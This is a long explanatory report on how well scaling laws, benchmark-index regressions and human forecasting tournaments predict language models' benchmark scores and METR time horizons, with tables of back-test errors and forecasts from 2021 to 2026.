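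Lourie and colleagues also found that the curves depend on seemingly minor details. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two different text collections followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text, but one collection looked much better when loss was measured on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one research group's data and followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same text collection. One difference was that the groups used different numbers of answer options.

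### A ladder of small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict large models' scores on individual tests with little compute. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, at four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and with four amounts of data for each size. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. Its biggest run used roughly an eightieth of the 7-billion model's compute and a two-hundredth of the 13-billion model's.

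Instead of the loss on general text, they used the loss on the correct answers to each test. For MMLU the fitted curve was

$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A second curve turned that loss into a score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{-4.83\,(L - 0.62)}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, these give a loss of about 0.75 and a score of about 51.5%, but the model scored about 49%. With unrounded constants the error was only 0.6 points, so rounding them to two decimals is enough to move the forecast by a couple of points.

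On MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of physical and social common sense, the ladder's predictions were off by about two points or less for both target models. On the other four tests, they were off by 6.9 points on average.

| Test | Error, 7-billion model | Error, 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
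| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |

On both ARC tests, the scores predicted from the ladder of small models were lower than the large models' actual scores. Bhagia and colleagues had excluded two other tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were too noisy.

The choice of loss made a large difference on some tests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, using the loss on general web text instead of the loss on correct answers cut the error on ARC Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9, but raised the error on HellaSwag from 1.2 to 3.7. Averaged over the eight tests, the web-text loss gave slightly smaller errors for both models. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred the loss on correct answers because it did better on the two tests with by far the most questions, whose scores depend least on chance.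 That is sensible, but someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet would have to choose a loss without seeing any of these errors.

They also tried a loss that takes the wrong answer options into account, which Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. This loss improved predictions on OpenBookQA but raised the MMLU errors from under one point to 9 and 10 points.

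The tests on which the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated most between successive snapshots tended to have the largest errors in the second step, which predicts the score from the loss. A developer can measure this fluctuation before training the large model, which could help identify the less reliable forecasts.

The good results also depended on the answer format. Bhagia and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model gave to its text, without showing the model a list of lettered options. When they used the usual lettered format, the small models scored at chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. They predicted MMLU scores to within half a point only by using snapshots of the target models, taken up to halfway through training for the smaller target and up to a quarter of the way for the larger.

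Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, used the two-step method with the ordinary pretraining loss and fitted the second curve only after scores had risen above chance. Using models with up to 3 billion parameters, they predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model with an error of 5% and a 13-billion-parameter model with an error of 10%.

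### Sorting questions by difficulty

A test mixes easy and hard questions, and a single curve may fit none of them well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, dealt with this at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They gave small models 100 attempts at each question and put questions with similar pass rates across the models into the same group. For each group they fitted

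$$y(C) = g + (1 - g)\,e^{-aC^{-b} - c}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing, $a$ and $b$ set how fast the score rises with compute, and $c$ sets a ceiling below 100%, since some questions have ambiguous or wrong answers.

The researchers dropped groups of questions on which scores hardly improved with compute, or whose curves had implausibly low ceilings. On BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, this left only about half of the questions. They then estimated the full-test score from the score on the remaining questions, using a curve that they adjusted to pass through the results of an existing large model, which they called an anchor.

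The target model had about 70 billion parameters. The small models had between 122 million and 12 billion, and the largest of them used about a twenty-seventh of the target's compute. Across eight tests of mathematics, coding, reading and knowledge, the average error was 1.63 points in the results table (1.36 in the abstract), and the largest error was 2.38. Fitting a single curve from compute to score gave an average error of 3.10 points, and the usual method of predicting scores through training loss gave 5.29.

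Much of the accuracy came from the anchor. Without one, the average error rose to 3.96 points and the largest to 8.80, which is worse than the single curve. One of the anchors was Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model about as large as the target. A developer training a model stronger than any that exists would have no anchor near the score it wants to predict.

### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

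Two more recent papers argue that scores are predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the training budget with two constants, provided that the number of training tokens per parameter stays the same. Its experiments go up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and it extrapolates to budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a model to extrapolate from openly published training runs, but it still describes predicting such scores reliably as a challenge.

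Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a measure that predicts a model's score better than its loss on general text does. They gave the model a worked solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when given them. From these records they computed 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions.

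To test the method, they fitted curves to published snapshots from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They then predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. For each test, they chose the measure that best predicted the later snapshots within those 80,000 steps.

The new method's average error was 2.4 points, against 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. It was the most accurate on five tests, the loss curves on three and the compute curves on two. Patel and colleagues call their method comparable on the tests where it was less accurate, which is generous, since on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exactly right.

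This is also an easier problem than the others, because the early and late snapshots come from the same training run. Such predictions could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but Patel and colleagues haven't shown that curves from a small model apply to a large one. For harder reasoning tests, they extrapolated only the stand-in measure, not the score.

| Back-test | Extrapolation in compute | Average error | What made the problem easier |
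|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 6 points | Predicted overall scores, not single tasks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | About 80 and 200 times | 4 points | Two noisy tests left out, same data and design as the target |
| Xu and colleagues | About 27 times | 1.6 points | An existing model of similar size served as anchor |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times | 2.4 points | Early and late results from the same run |

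These used different tests and models, so the table is not a ranking of methods.

### Fitting curves to everyone's models

Training a series of increasingly large models takes money and a known training recipe. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this by using about 100 public models. Its principal component analysis covered the scores of 77 of these models, from 21 families, on common benchmarks. Three measures, each a weighted combination of those scores, accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a general ability score, accounted for nearly 80%.

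Within each family, the general ability score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families scored higher than others at the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted scores from the three measures instead of from compute, again with an S-curve. They fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, and tested it on the 30 models trained with more.

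The method predicted performance well on four skills that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and did much better than compute. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to exclude more of the stronger models from the fit, because the usual cutoff left in so many near-perfect models that the test was trivial. They also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an agent benchmark, using models that scored at least ten points lower.

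In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to check them after four months. By September they had 20 newer models to check against, including Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest at the time. The predictions for the emergent skills held up. The researchers called the forecasts for school mathematics problems "reasonable" and those for plain prompting, without step-by-step reasoning, "a bit off". These judgements are less precise than an error in points, but Ruan and colleagues had committed to the check before the results existed.

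The formulas predict a new model's other scores from its scores on standard benchmarks. So this success shows that the relation between tests held for four months and for stronger models, but it didn't require predicting how strong those models would be.

### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the best benchmark score future models would reach at a given time. Each method started from either training compute or release date. It then predicted the benchmark score directly, or first predicted either the general ability score or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

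They tested all six on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting on all the earlier groups. The errors below are averages in percentage points that give more weight to large misses.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
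| Through the general ability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best results both came from using the release date, the simplest input. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. They chose the second-best method, which predicts a model's Arena rating from its release date and then its score from that rating, because the data it needs are public for nearly all leading models. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be.

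"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the paper gave one forecast for a simple scaffold and one for the best scaffolds anyone had built.

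| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

The gap between the columns is large because the scaffold strongly affects a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best scaffolds was about six points too high, or roughly four months of progress at the pace it implied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available in January 2026, had scored 80.9% when it came out in November 2025. The method still clearly beat a forecast of no change from 62.2%, which would have been almost 19 points too low. The later section on surveys and tournaments covers the end-of-2025 results more fully.

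Pimpale and colleagues had expected the opposite error. They warned that their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for models that reason at length before answering, which OpenAI had introduced with o1 in 2024. They forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% in March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench scores to reach the expert level, the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range is nearly eight years wide because there were few frontier models to fit, and it is too wide to be of much use for planning.

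### What back-tests leave out

Most of these studies excluded the questions they couldn't fit. OpenAI explained that it left out problems that small models almost never solve because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The reported errors therefore cover only skills that small models already have to some degree. These back-tests provide no error figure for predicting skills that small models lack, such as a dangerous capability that first appears in the next model.

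The most accurate tests also keep the training recipe the same throughout. Bhagia and colleagues gave their ladder the same data and architecture as the targets, and Xu and colleagues even kept the same schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When Xu and colleagues varied parts of the recipe, models with the same loss got different scores. At equal loss, smaller models could beat larger ones on a Chinese exam, and one learning-rate schedule gave consistently worse results than another on school mathematics. They warned that their method doesn't cover the late phase of training when developers add high-quality data, which can raise scores quickly.

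In practice, developers change the training recipe between generations to outperform the old scaling curve. Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic data, were far more capable than other models trained with similar compute, so a forecast based only on compute would have underestimated them.

Nearly all of this work concerns pretraining. That was a reasonable simplification in 2023, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. But much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning when answering, and predictions based only on pretraining compute leave out both.

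Patel and colleagues made a start on this with snapshots from the post-training of a reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B. Their stand-in measures followed a smooth curve, extrapolated well to nearly twice the compute, and rose with the benchmark scores at those snapshots. The reinforcement-learning curves in the previous section were also reliable only up to about twice the compute.

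## Predicting a new model's score on one test from its scores on others

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes benchmark scores the same day. METR publishes its time horizon for the model weeks later, if at all. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and METR added its result on February 4, 2026. In the meantime, outsiders predict the time horizon from the published scores.

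### From an index to a number of hours

Such predictions are possible because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

The ECI condenses this overlap into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

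$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The second step is a straight-line fit of the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, $H$, against ability:

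$$\ln H = a + b\,C_m$$

Ho and colleagues got $a = -4.58$ and $b = 3.69$, with $H$ in minutes. They put GPT-5's ability at 2.65, which gives a horizon of about three hours. METR's figure at the time was 2 hours 18 minutes. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which an increase of about five points doubles the horizon.

Ho and colleagues fitted the line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fit accounts for, so 1 would be perfect. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gave an R² of 0.75 when used alone, and the median across 18 benchmarks used individually was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better.

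The index therefore predicts scores better than most single tests do. But Ho and colleagues chose the held-out models at random, so many of them lay between models already in the fit. A new frontier model usually lies beyond all the fitted models, so predicting its score means extending the line past the data.

### Five forecasts from the winter of 2025–26

In December 2025 Epoch AI applied the regression to three new models. According to a news report by Mordi, the fit had an R² of 0.92 and ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, GPT-5.2 second and Claude Opus 4.5 third. Two months later a forecaster polled Twitter followers about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out on the same day. The poll used no formula, so it gives an idea of how accurate informed guesses are.

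The results below are METR's, after its March 2026 correction, as listed in Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*

| Model | Method | Forecast | METR's result (95% interval) | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECI regression | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours (2.3 to 6.5) | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | ECI regression | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours (3.2 to 14.4) | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ECI regression | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.7) | 1.9 |
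| Claude Opus 4.6 | Poll | 7.9 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Poll | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours (3.2 to 14.3) | 0.7 |

The regression ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of the three new models, but that model came last. The regression's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.6, or nearly three months of progress if horizons double every four months. This is barely better than predicting no change. METR's longest published horizon in early December was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and predicting 173 minutes for all three new models would have missed by a factor of 1.65.

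The poll's estimates were off by a factor of 1.5 for both models, and its respondents wrongly expected OpenAI's model to lead. Three forecasts and two guesses are far too few to rank the methods, but they show that even with an R² of 0.92, a forecast can be off by nearly a factor of two for a particular model.

METR also revised its own figures. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's first results for the two February models as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The March correction lowered these to 12.0 and 5.8 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include any forecast between 5.3 and 66 hours.

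### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and released it only to selected partners. Donahue's forecast for the model is dated the same day, before METR had tested it. The forecast used 19 models that had both a METR horizon and an ability score, which Donahue calculated from developers' reported results for their own models. A straight line fitted to the 14 most recent models, roughly those since OpenAI's o1, had an R² of 0.977 and predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

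Alexander Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked for METR and Epoch AI, used the AECI instead. Anthropic had published the AECI values only as a chart, so Barry read them off it. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, his fit for the 50% time horizon had an R² above 0.99. He predicted that Mythos Preview would have a time horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

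Barry warned in advance that nobody would be able to check the first number, because METR's longest task takes people 30 hours and very few take more than 16. The 80% horizon would be short enough to measure, so that was the forecast that could be checked.

METR published its result on May 8. The 50% horizon was above 16 hours, too long to estimate accurately, and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Barry's forecast for the 80% horizon was 1.8 times too high.

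| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight line through recent models | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Barry, April | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Barry, revised in May | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| METR, early version of the model | above 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

However, METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, from February or March, while the AECI value came from the version Anthropic launched in April. Barry points this out in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, and adds that readers had wrongly taken METR's result to mean the model was a smaller jump than expected.

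AISI tested both versions on a simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The early version finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least that much almost one time in five, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the later version completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the later (April) version much stronger than the early one, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

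In that combined measure, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, so the two versions of Mythos Preview were perhaps four months apart. Barry's error on the 80% horizon equals a little over three months of progress, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. The difference between versions could explain the whole error if software skills improved as much as hacking skills did, but nobody has measured whether they did.

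The same argument weakens Donahue's forecast of 2.7 hours, which looks like the better one. Donahue used the scores that Anthropic published at launch. If the launched version was stronger than the one METR tested, its 80% horizon was probably longer than 3.1 hours, and the 2.7-hour forecast would have been further off than it seems.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, it recalculated the AECI from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which changed all the values slightly. Barry reran the same regression for this reason, not in response to METR's result. The Mythos Preview forecast fell by about 16%, and the Claude Opus 4.7 forecast fell from 18.8 hours to 15.4. For Opus 4.8, the new fit gave 20.0 hours at 50% success and 2.8 at 80%. The two Opus models' forecasts can't be compared with measured horizons. METR lists Opus 4.7 among recent models without one, and according to *On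 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart ended with Mythos Preview in May.

### How a fit with an R² above 0.99 can miss

A high R² partly reflects how widely the models in the fit vary. METR's horizons run from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, about seven and a half doublings. If models were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.92 would still leave a typical error of a factor of 1.5, about the size of the error in December. An R² of 0.99 would leave a factor of 1.16. These error estimates apply only to models within the range, not to a new model with a longer horizon.

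Donahue's alternative fits show what can happen there. All six used the same 19 models.

| Shape of the curve | R² | Forecast for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 hours |
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 hours |
| Sigmoid | 0.970 | 11.8 hours |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 hours |
| Two straight pieces | 0.972 | 16.8 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 hours |

The cubic had the highest R² but gave the least believable prediction, 7.7 hours, which is well below what METR had measured for Opus 4.6, a weaker model by these scores. A cubic is flexible enough that the last few points can determine which way it bends. When Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was between 17% and 32% for all six curves.

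A high R² is weaker evidence of accurate prediction when the sample is small, because any two points lie on a straight line and four often lie near one. Donahue got an R² of 0.968 from BrowseComp, a web-research test, using only four models, but the typical error on a model left out of the fit was 28%. Ho and colleagues got 0.97 from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but warned against reading much into it because only about ten models had both scores.

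A single index also hides what each company is good at. One can predict a model's horizon by starting from GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 3.4 hours, and doubling the horizon for every five points. With the ECI values in Epoch AI's table, this rule overpredicts for Gemini 3 Pro (5.2 hours, against the 3.7 METR measured) and GPT-5.3-Codex (8.0 against 5.8), and underpredicts for Claude Opus 4.5 (3.4 against 4.9) and Opus 4.6 (6.7 against 12.0). Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when Claude models did better than the index implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image test. METR's tasks are mostly software, so it's not surprising that an average over many kinds of tests underpredicts the results of companies that concentrate on code.

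This may also be why the AECI fits so well. Models from one company probably share the same strengths, which removes much of the scatter. The fit would then be weak evidence of how well the AECI would fit other companies' models, or a Claude model that Anthropic had trained differently.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. Donahue's scores were based on 26 reported benchmarks for Opus 4.6, 10 for Mythos Preview and 5 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Donahue's earlier research found that developers report scores about 1.1 points higher on average than outside testers get. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but in the first days after a release, few scores other than the company's own may be available.

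The index also changes when new models join it. The forecaster who ran the February poll also fitted a regression on ten benchmarks. It at first put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because of Opus's high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Then Google published its scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so well on those puzzles that the method rated them as easier. The updated regression put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead. METR found that Opus's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's, so in this case the extra data made the forecast worse.

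A shift that moves every model's score equally doesn't affect the predictions, because the regression adjusts for it. For example, Anthropic once set the zero point of its AECI using the wrong one of two models that were both called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and corrected it in the next system card. Uneven shifts do affect the predictions, because they change the gaps between models. In Epoch AI's trend table, Opus 4.5 is three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a later page comparing the same models, shows a gap of one point. If horizons double every five points, this reduces the predicted difference between the two models' horizons from about 50% to about 15%.

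The score being predicted can also change when the test is revised. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that revising the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January changed the estimates for individual models by between −57% and +55%. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, so a forecast of three hours would have been too high before the revision and too low after it. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others.

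Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Older models have horizons in that flat range, which would help to explain why Donahue's quadratic curve gave 27.1 hours with them and 16.1 without them.

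The test has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models. AISI has the same problem with its own hacking tasks, where Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest. The problem also affects researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, which is covered with the surveys in the next section.

### Above and below the trend line

The simplest prediction for a model with no scores yet is that it will follow the trend. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

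Anthropic's trend line for the AECI, fitted to models up to Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 points a year. Its system card for Opus 4.7 reports that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Someone who had taken Mythos Preview as the start of a faster trend would have badly overestimated Opus 4.7's score.

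The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Donahue notes that Anthropic's estimate ranged from 1.86 times to 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the bend in the line. Outsiders disagreed about whether there was a jump at all. In a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one side held that Mythos Preview was on trend on the public index but showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index. The other side replied that both claims rested on the same AECI data.

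Epoch AI's table lists 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. A straight line through their scores on the public index comes within a point of the last one, Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored about two points below the line. Neither gap means much, because each score is uncertain by about three points.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, while the same line would reach about 168. That puts the model roughly five months ahead of the line, though a point or two of the gap may come from an upward shift in the index since the table. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was much closer to the line.

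Converting a score of 174 into hours means extrapolating the regression far beyond any model METR has measured. If the horizon doubles every five points, the predicted horizon is about 94 hours starting from GPT-5 and about 167 hours starting from Opus 4.6, while METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

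## Surveys and tournaments: how well people forecast benchmark scores

People who answer surveys or enter forecasting tournaments usually forecast the best score any model will reach by a certain date, rather than the score of one named model. This is easier in some ways. They don't have to guess which company will be ahead, and one disappointing release matters less because a rival may do better. They also know the best score can't fall below today's.

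How accurate a forecast looks depends heavily on the closing date, though. In a contest that closed on June 30, 2022, forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that a result of 50.3% came out that day. The record had been about 7% the day before, so the forecast would have been too high if the contest had closed then.

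Forecasts of this kind are also less useful to a developer than to a government. If there is an even chance that some model will reach 60% by December, the chance that a particular company's next model will do so is lower, and the survey respondents didn't estimate how much lower.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created MATH, set up that contest in August 2021. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probability forecasts, and asked them to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

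The forecasters predicted that the best score on the MMLU exam in June 2022 would be 57.1%, but it was 68%. This result and the one on MATH were both in the far tail of their forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether an image classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it.

Weak forecasters or tools may not fully explain the errors. Hypermind's software capped how wide a forecast could be, which probably made some forecasters look overconfident. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software had no such cap. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026. Steinhardt himself had found even Hypermind's longer-range prediction, over 50% by 2025, surprisingly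 high.

Forecasts for June 2023 were better. Steinhardt also registered forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with other people's. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already have given 74.2%.

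Steinhardt had also written down reasons for the numbers, including a list of ways MATH scores might improve. Steinhardt expected only some of these to work out within the year, but most did.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. For four questions about AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

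| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they still gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The four errors were probably correlated, as is usual with benchmarks.

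The superforecasters' errors may have come partly from not knowing the field's latest results. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's opening round they gave a 95% chance to a MATH score below 55% in 2024. Minerva, the system behind the 50.3% result, came out around the time they made those forecasts. They raised them in the final round.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it weakly better than predicting no change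 but no better than extending the trend.

The superforecasters and experts underrated AI, but they were not cautious about technology in general. They were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which superforecasters expected to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and experts expected to cost $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI a year later. The survey drew 421 respondents, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the group as fairly junior. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

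Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much higher scores on two of the five benchmarks. The table gives the starting points before and after the announcement where they differ.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
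| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

This is a good record for a year in which scores on some of these tests doubled or tripled, though two of the results make it look slightly better than it is. On FrontierMath, the pooled forecast was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd missed by seven points, only two fewer than the nine-point error from predicting no change from o3's score.

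The tests also changed, with OSWorld's maintainers altering most of its tasks in July 2025. The starting score for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own testing and the final one from Epoch AI's testing, which tends to give lower scores (18.7% for o3). The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

Forecasters underestimated scores most on Cybench, a hacking test, and Epoch AI read their few dozen written explanations to find out why. Some forecasters had focused on how hard the tasks were and had not extended the existing trend. Others had expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that would bring scrutiny, so that public results would lag behind what models could do. Anthropic did publish its score, reporting that its model solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had managed to set up.

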